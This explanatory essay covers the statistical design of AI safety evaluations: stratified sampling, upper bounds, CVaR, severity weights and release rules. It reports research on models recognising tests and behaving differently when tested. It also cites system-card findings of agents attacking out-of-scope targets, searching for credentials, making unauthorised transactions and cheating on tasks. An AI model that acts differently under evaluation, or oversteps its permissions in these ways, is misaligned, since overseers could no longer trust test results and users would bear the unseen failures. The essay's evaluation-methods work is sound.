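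The detector relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or doing homework. The 26.8% figure is less general than it seems because nearly all of it comes from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation. On several of the other scheming tests, the model never mentioned being tested.

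In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. The chance that a model rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. They call this an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. Within each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best. A new model could therefore seem safer than its predecessor partly because it recognises more of the tests.

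### Why recognition matters more in an enriched test

An enriched test concentrates on risky inputs, and if the evaluator writes those inputs, they are likely to look artificial. In the earlier example with ten million conversations, the risky 1% account for 95% of failures. Suppose the evaluator invents the risky conversations, and the model recognises them all as tests and fails only a quarter as often on them. The estimated failure rate will be 0.006% instead of 0.021%, and sampling weights can't correct the error. If the model recognised only the ordinary conversations as tests and failed a quarter as often on those, the estimate would fall by just 4%.

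The evaluator can avoid much of the problem by drawing the risky conversations from real traffic, as in deployment simulation. Some of these will still look like tests, but they would look that way in use too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, makes this point about suspicion aroused by the task itself. If such tasks are as common in the test as in use, the suspicion should be too, and the test can still represent use. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario seemed. Adding realistic names and dates to an implausible task may therefore do little to reduce awareness.

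The close match between simulated and real traffic in the OpenAI study may not hold for risky conversations. The 5.12% and 5.38% are averages over all traffic, and the study gives no separate figures for them. It also tested a favourable case, in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. In a real forecast, the earlier answers come from an older model. Li and colleagues found that a transcript's original author affected whether models took it for a test, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models.

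An evaluator should therefore measure recognition separately in each stratum and compare it with recognition in real conversations of the same kind. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison for whole tests. In most of its safety tests, the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often as it did in real use, but it did so more often in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The report notes that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

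### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, one model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse a dangerous instruction to pour something, but it poured anyway. The study found no systematic effect of such suspicions on the outcome, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion and 39% of the others. This difference doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may prompt both suspicion and caution.

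To test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers can alter its internal activity so that it is less aware of being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more.

Experiments that suppress a model's awareness of being tested can exaggerate the effect of that awareness, because they can also weaken refusals directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified neurons in the open model QwQ-32B whose activity changed when the model wrote that it was being tested, then held them at their usual level. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it also refused fewer harmful requests.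 The loss of these remarks explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall occurred because the same neurons also contribute directly to refusing. Unspoken awareness could explain at most the remaining 39–47%. These figures come from one model, and they leave room for awareness to have a substantial effect.

Removing a model's remarks about being tested doesn't necessarily stop it from behaving differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add a certain kind of note to their code more often in tests than in use. They resampled one model's reasoning until it no longer mentioned tests, but the model still added the notes 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model the gap was 65 points. Because the researchers had trained the models to do this, the results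 show that unspoken recognition of a test can affect behaviour, but not that it commonly does.

The effect can also go in the other direction. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought someone was testing its abilities than when it thought someone was testing its limits. When they inserted either belief into its reasoning, 10 of 11 insertions changed compliance in the expected direction. A recognisable test could therefore overestimate a failure rate if it looks like a test of ability, or underestimate it if it looks like a safety check.

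The objection is right that a high recognition rate doesn't measure bias, so an evaluator can't use it to correct a result. But the evidence is too mixed to assume the bias is zero. A developer could measure the bias by taking real risky conversations, giving half of them the format of a typical test, and comparing the failure rates. If the model failed on 2% of the unaltered conversations and 1% of the altered ones, about 2,300 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

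## What would a complete evaluation do and report?

This example design uses invented figures. A developer wants to know how often a new chatbot model mishandles conversations, and it can grade up to 50,000 conversations. It will replay real messages to the model, as in deployment simulation. A classifier first sorts recent traffic into three strata. *Crisis* conversations show signs of suicidal intent or psychosis. *Sensitive* conversations lack those signs but touch on subjects such as self-harm, drugs or violence. The rest are *ordinary*.

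A pilot gives rough failure rates for the two small strata. For ordinary conversations, the developer has to use a rate from monitoring of the previous model, because a pilot of a few thousand cases would almost never include a failure that happens once in 50,000 conversations.

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Pilot failure rate | Failures in ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0.002% | 198 |
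| Sensitive | 1% | 0.5% | 500 |
| Crisis | 0.1% | 5% | 500 |
| All | 100% | 0.012% | 1,198 |

The two small strata are 1.1% of traffic and cause 83% of the failures.

### Dividing the budget

The best allocation depends on what the developer wants to know. Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall rate. To compare strata with one another, a stratum's share of traffic no longer matters, and sampling in proportion to the standard deviation alone gives the smallest average variance for the differences between strata. The results are almost opposite:

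| Design | Ordinary | Sensitive | Crisis | Standard error of the overall rate, as a share of that rate | Standard error of the crisis rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 49,450 | 500 | 50 | 41% | 3.1 |
| Best for the overall rate | 41,400 | 6,600 | 2,000 | 20% | 0.49 |
| Best for comparing strata | 760 | 12,040 | 37,200 | 134% | 0.11 |
| Compromise, with 4,000 in reserve | 35,400 | 5,600 | 5,000 | 21% | 0.31 |

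The design for comparing strata is useless for estimating the overall rate, because 760 conversations have to represent nearly all the traffic. The compromise loses almost no precision on the overall rate. It sets a minimum of 5,000 cases per stratum, holds back 4,000, and divides the rest between the ordinary and sensitive strata by Neyman's rule.

The minimum of 5,000 cases comes from the developer's release decision. Suppose the developer will release the model only if the upper bound on the failure rate in crisis conversations is below 3%. To have an 80% chance of passing, the model needs a true failure rate of 2.1% or lower if the evaluation uses 2,000 cases, but 2.4% is low enough with 5,000.

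### What to settle before the run

Before anyone sees a result, the developer should write down the version and cut-off of the classifier that defines the strata, the judge's instructions, the decision rule, and how it will use the reserve. Someone who already knows that the crisis rate is 5% can easily find reasons why 6% is a sensible limit, or why some of the failing conversations belong in another stratum.

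If the system handles ten million conversations a day, each graded conversation in the ordinary stratum represents about 280 of them, so two experts should confirm any failure there. Pinterest also sets a standard for its judge in advance. According to Dobi and colleagues, the company starts publishing a new violation rate internally only after the language model's labels agree closely enough with the majority vote of three human labels. It also calculates its sample size from the smallest weekly change a team needs to detect.

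The decision rule in this example has four limits, each on a 95% upper bound: 0.05% overall, 0.03% for ordinary conversations, 1% for sensitive ones and 3% for crisis ones.

The reserve is for a slice that nobody anticipated. Halfway through grading, a grader might notice that six of the failures in the sensitive stratum involve people who want to stop taking psychiatric medication. These people make up only 5% of the stratum, or about 140 conversations, so their failure rate would be 4.3%. But when a slice is chosen because its observed failure rate is high, its true rate is usually lower. The developer therefore draws 2,000 new conversations from the slice and calculates its reported failure rate from those alone. The plan should also specify which limit such a slice has to meet. If no slice turns up, the 4,000 cases go to the ordinary stratum.

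### The results, stratum by stratum

Suppose no such slice appears, the reserve is still unspent, and the graders find 1, 28 and 250 failures. The developer can then publish this table:

| | Ordinary | Sensitive | Crisis | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations graded | 35,400 | 5,600 | 5,000 | 46,000 |
| Failures found | 1 | 28 | 250 | 279 |
| Failure rate | 0.003% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.013% |
| Upper bound on the rate | 0.013% | 0.69% | 5.5% | 0.023% |
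| Expected failures a day | 280 | 500 | 500 | 1,280 |
| Upper bound on failures a day | 1,330 | 690 | 550 | 2,340 |

The overall upper bound is smaller than the sum of the three strata's upper bounds, because all three strata are unlikely to be at their upper bounds at once. A stratum's margin is its upper bound minus its estimate. A common way to approximate the overall upper bound is to square the three margins, add the squares, take the square root, and add the result to the overall estimate. For daily failures, that gives 1,280 + √(1,050² + 190² + 50²), or about 2,340.

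*Expected failures per day* is the failure rate times the daily volume. It makes a rate of 0.013% easier to picture, but it counts a clumsy answer the same as a dangerous one, and it rises as traffic grows. The upper bounds show that ordinary conversations contribute by far the most uncertainty, even though they contribute the fewest expected failures, because their estimate is based on only one failure.

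The *worst-stratum rate* is the highest failure rate in any stratum, here 5%. It measures the risk to people in crisis, but not how many of them there are or the risk to everyone else. It also depends on how the developer defined the strata. If the developer had merged the crisis and sensitive strata, their combined rate would have been 0.9%.

*Severity-weighted loss* multiplies the expected failures in each stratum by the harm of a typical failure there. If a failure counts as 1 in an ordinary conversation, 5 in a sensitive one and 20 in a crisis one, the daily loss is 280 + 2,500 + 10,000 = 12,780, and crisis conversations account for 78% of it. The total is only as reliable as the weights, however precise it looks.

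### The mean loss in the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean loss in the worst x% of cases, for a chosen x. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a system that scores 0 in 4% of runs, 0.5 in 8% and 1 in the rest. Its average score is 0.92. The worst 10% of runs are the 4% that scored 0 and another 6% that scored 0.5, so they average 0.3.

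CVaR sounds ideal for rare failures, but in its usual form it adds nothing when a conversation simply passes or fails. If a failure has a loss of 1 and the failure rate p is below the chosen share α, the worst cases include every failure and some successes, so:

CVaR = p/α

In the example, the mean loss in the worst 0.1% of conversations is 0.0128%/0.1%, or 12.8%, which is the overall average rescaled. The patchy and even models described at the start both score 50% on this measure, because both fail in 0.05% of conversations.

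Bourigault and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and their experiments show it too. They studied how to divide a testing budget between the steps of an AI workflow. On multiple-choice questions, scored so that confident mistakes earned almost nothing, an allocation designed for CVaR was clearly more accurate than one designed for the average in 23 of 24 settings. On questions about financial reports, the two targets were almost the same, and the CVaR design was clearly worse in 15 of 16 settings. Small pilots could also miss a rare but important outcome, which led the method to give that step too few samples. The researchers addressed this by averaging the targeted allocation with one based on how often the workflow reaches each step.

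Severity scores only partly fix CVaR. With the weights above, the worst 0.005% of conversations are the 500 crisis failures a day, and their mean loss is 20. If the crisis failure rate doubled, the mean would still be 20. So CVaR with a very small tail share measures how bad failures are but not how often they happen, while CVaR with a large tail share reproduces the average.

A more useful version first works out an expected loss for each input and then averages over the riskiest inputs. On this version, the worst 0.1% of inputs have a CVaR of 50% for the patchy model and 0.05% for the even one. The developer in the example can use the stratum rates as a rough substitute. The worst 1% of traffic consists of all the crisis conversations and nine tenths of the sensitive ones:

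(0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5%) / 1 = 0.95%

The true CVaR is at least this high, because each stratum's rate averages its riskiest inputs with safer ones. To measure it, the developer would need to sample many answers to each input. With only a few, inputs that failed by chance would be counted among the riskiest, and the estimated CVaR would be too high.

The reported figure depends heavily on the chosen share of inputs. The same results give 5% for the worst 0.1% of inputs, 0.95% for the worst 1% and 0.2% for the worst 5%. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to avoid bad outcomes to an adjustable degree, offers no rule for choosing the share in a particular deployment. Until such a rule exists, evaluators should fix the share before the run and publish results for at least two shares.

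### Two models that swap places

Suppose the developer puts a second model, B, through the same test:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found in ordinary, sensitive and crisis conversations | 1, 28, 250 | 4, 28, 50 |
| Expected failures a day | 1,280 | 1,720 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% of outcomes | 12.8% | 17.2% |
| Worst-stratum rate | 5% | 1% |
| Severity-weighted loss a day | 12,780 | 5,620 |
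| CVaR, worst 1% of inputs | 0.95% | 0.55% |

Model A does better on the average, and therefore also on the CVaR of outcomes, but Model B does better on every other measure. The average is the least reliable measure here, because A's advantage depends on it having one failure in ordinary conversations to B's four. If the models were equally safe in ordinary conversations, a split at least this uneven would occur 38% of the time. The difference in crisis failures, 250 for A and 50 for B, is too large to plausibly be chance.

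Rankings of real models may change less. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. Three language models judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and *SHARP* combined the scores into one risk figure per prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts (3.78 against 3.50).

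The other nine models have the same rank on both measures, which weakens the paper's argument that averages hide differences in the tail, at least for this set of prompts. The worst 5% is also only about 45 prompts. Abhishek and colleagues advise against a strict ranking and group models with overlapping confidence intervals into the same tier.

### Turning results into a decision

Model A fails under the rule fixed in advance. Its overall upper bound of 0.023% is well within the limit, but its upper bound for crisis conversations is 5.5%, above the 3% limit. Model B passes all four limits, with upper bounds of 0.032% overall and 1.3% for crisis conversations. If the rule had included only the overall limit, both models would have passed and A would have looked slightly better.

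A limit on the upper bound makes the developer responsible for producing enough evidence. If the limit applied to the measured rate instead, a small test would be the easiest way to pass. A model that fails in 5% of crisis conversations has a 36% chance of getting through 20 of them without a failure.

When a model must pass a test for each of several limits, no statistical correction is needed to protect the public. A model that exceeds one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that limit's test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Repeated attempts do need a correction, because a model exactly at a limit has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten fresh tests. The rule therefore has to set how many attempts the developer gets and what must change between them.

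If Model A fails the test, the developer could still send crisis conversations to Model B and use A for the rest, then test that combination as a new system. After release, the developer can track the same strata. Pinterest automatically alerts an employee when a weekly change exceeds the smallest change its measurement can reliably detect.

*SHARP* proposes the simpler rule of accepting any model whose CVaR is below a chosen tolerance. This is easy to apply, but it sets one tolerance for all inputs, so a developer can't use it to allow more risk in some kinds of conversation than in others.

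### Who sets the severity weights?

Developers usually set the severity levels, because they write the test. OpenAI sorts misbehaviour by its coding agents into levels from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's intentions. These descriptions are clear enough for people to dispute, but they don't show how many level-2 incidents are as bad as one level-3 incident.

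Experts may not agree on how much worse one harm is than another. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) used expert estimates of severity to rate 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it. Five of the researchers also independently checked whether one benchmark had each of 196 safeguards against these problems. All five agreed on 117 of the safeguards, and their agreement score was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking whether a benchmark has a safeguard is easier than comparing the severity of harms.

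People who suffer or treat the harm have a better claim to set the weights than the team that wants to release the model. For the crisis stratum, those people would be clinicians and former patients. The developer can also avoid much of the argument by publishing the weight at which its conclusion changes. If sensitive and ordinary failures count equally, Model B has the lower total loss when a crisis failure counts for more than about 2.1 ordinary ones. Few people would set the weight lower than that, so there is no need to agree on whether it should be 5 or 50.

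### The case against judging by the worst slice

A rule based on the worst slice can reject good models by chance. Suppose an evaluation has 50 slices of 1,000 cases each, and the upper bound on the failure rate in every slice has a limit of 3%. A model that fails 1.3% of the time in every slice has a 98% chance of meeting any one limit, but only a 29% chance of meeting all 50. Adding limits protects users only by making the test harder for every model to pass, including safe ones.

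Evaluators can also keep dividing slices into smaller ones. If they split the crisis stratum by language, then by age, then by time of day, they will eventually find a group with only two conversations, both of which went wrong, and its failure rate will be 100%. Because every model has such a group, a critic who chooses the slice after seeing the results can make any model look unsafe. A developer with the same freedom can hide a bad slice by merging it into a larger one.

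The third objection is that looking only at the worst stratum can miss harm to people outside it. Suppose a change to Model A lowers the crisis failure rate from 5% to 4% but raises the ordinary rate from 0.003% to 0.03%. It prevents 100 crisis failures a day and causes about 2,700 ordinary ones. Even if each crisis failure counts as much as 20 ordinary ones, the change does more harm than good, but a developer who looks only at the worst stratum would approve it.

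These are good objections to ranking models by their worst slice, but they are much weaker against a few limits fixed in advance. The developer in the example has three strata, each with at least 5,000 cases and chosen for a reason that doesn't depend on the results. The developer sets a limit on a new slice only after taking a fresh sample. The ordinary stratum has its own limit, which would very probably have blocked the harmful change. Small groups need a limit even when they add little to the total, because the same people may return to the same kind of conversation and experience several failures.

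Choosing the strata and stopping at three are still judgements. A group too small to fill its own sample will always be averaged with others.

### What developers and testers publish now

*System cards*, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, already break down many results by category. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with instructions designed to tempt it into mistakes. Without its standard policy on asking for confirmation, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of tests, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate ranged from zero for destructive actions to 6.8% for unauthorised transactions. The policy lowered the overall rate to 3.0%, but only the breakdown shows that unauthorised transactions fell to 4.3% while data leaks stayed about the same (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). The table doesn't include sample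 sizes or upper bounds. If a category had 250 tests, a rate of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%.

OpenAI reports counts for its simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, so readers can estimate the uncertainty themselves. Astra had 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol had 73. If the two runs are treated as independent, the reduction from Sol to Astra is somewhere between 30% and 69%. Neither model had a flag at level 4, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on each model's rate of level 4 flags is about one in 18,000 tasks. Flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common, though the total fell. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version for the public, mentions that higher-severity flags roughly halved but omits the increase in flags for credential searches.

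The same card contains a better example of reporting by stratum. Britain's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. Reporting only the combined rate of 6.2% would hide this difference.

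Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports, even in its summary, which subjects the model handled better or worse than its predecessor. In long conversations, it handled biological weapons better, but surveillance and influence operations worse. In single exchanges, its rate of harmless answers was slightly lower, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. If only the average had been published, the two models could have looked equal.

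Independent testers differ in how much they combine results. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) merges five evaluations into a single index. The index penalizes refusals of harmless requests. Without this penalty, a model could meet any limit on harmful answers by refusing every request. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades each system overall and for each hazard on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". The grades are mostly relative to a reference built from two small open-weight models, so "Good" means competitive with current systems and doesn't correspond to a fixed number of failures.

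Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, reports a separate rate for each hazard in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon are 5.7% for help with chemical weapons, 6.2% for help with biological weapons and 8.0% for cheating on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model could get the same score by cheating every time in two of them and never in the rest.

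Testing one slice can lead a developer to change a model before release. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an early variant with OpenAI's external biological filters switched off, as described in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The variant rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, and then released the model on November 17. Variants with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the update restored a second layer of protection.

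None of these results can replace the stratum table, because they lack the traffic shares needed to combine the categories into an overall rate. OpenAI has both parts of such a table. It recommends deployment simulation for the range of risks likely to appear in traffic, and targeted tests for rare but severe ones. But its hard prompts are not a random sample of their categories. If OpenAI also drew a random sample within each category and published the category's share of traffic, readers could calculate the overall failure rate and see which users experience most of the failures.
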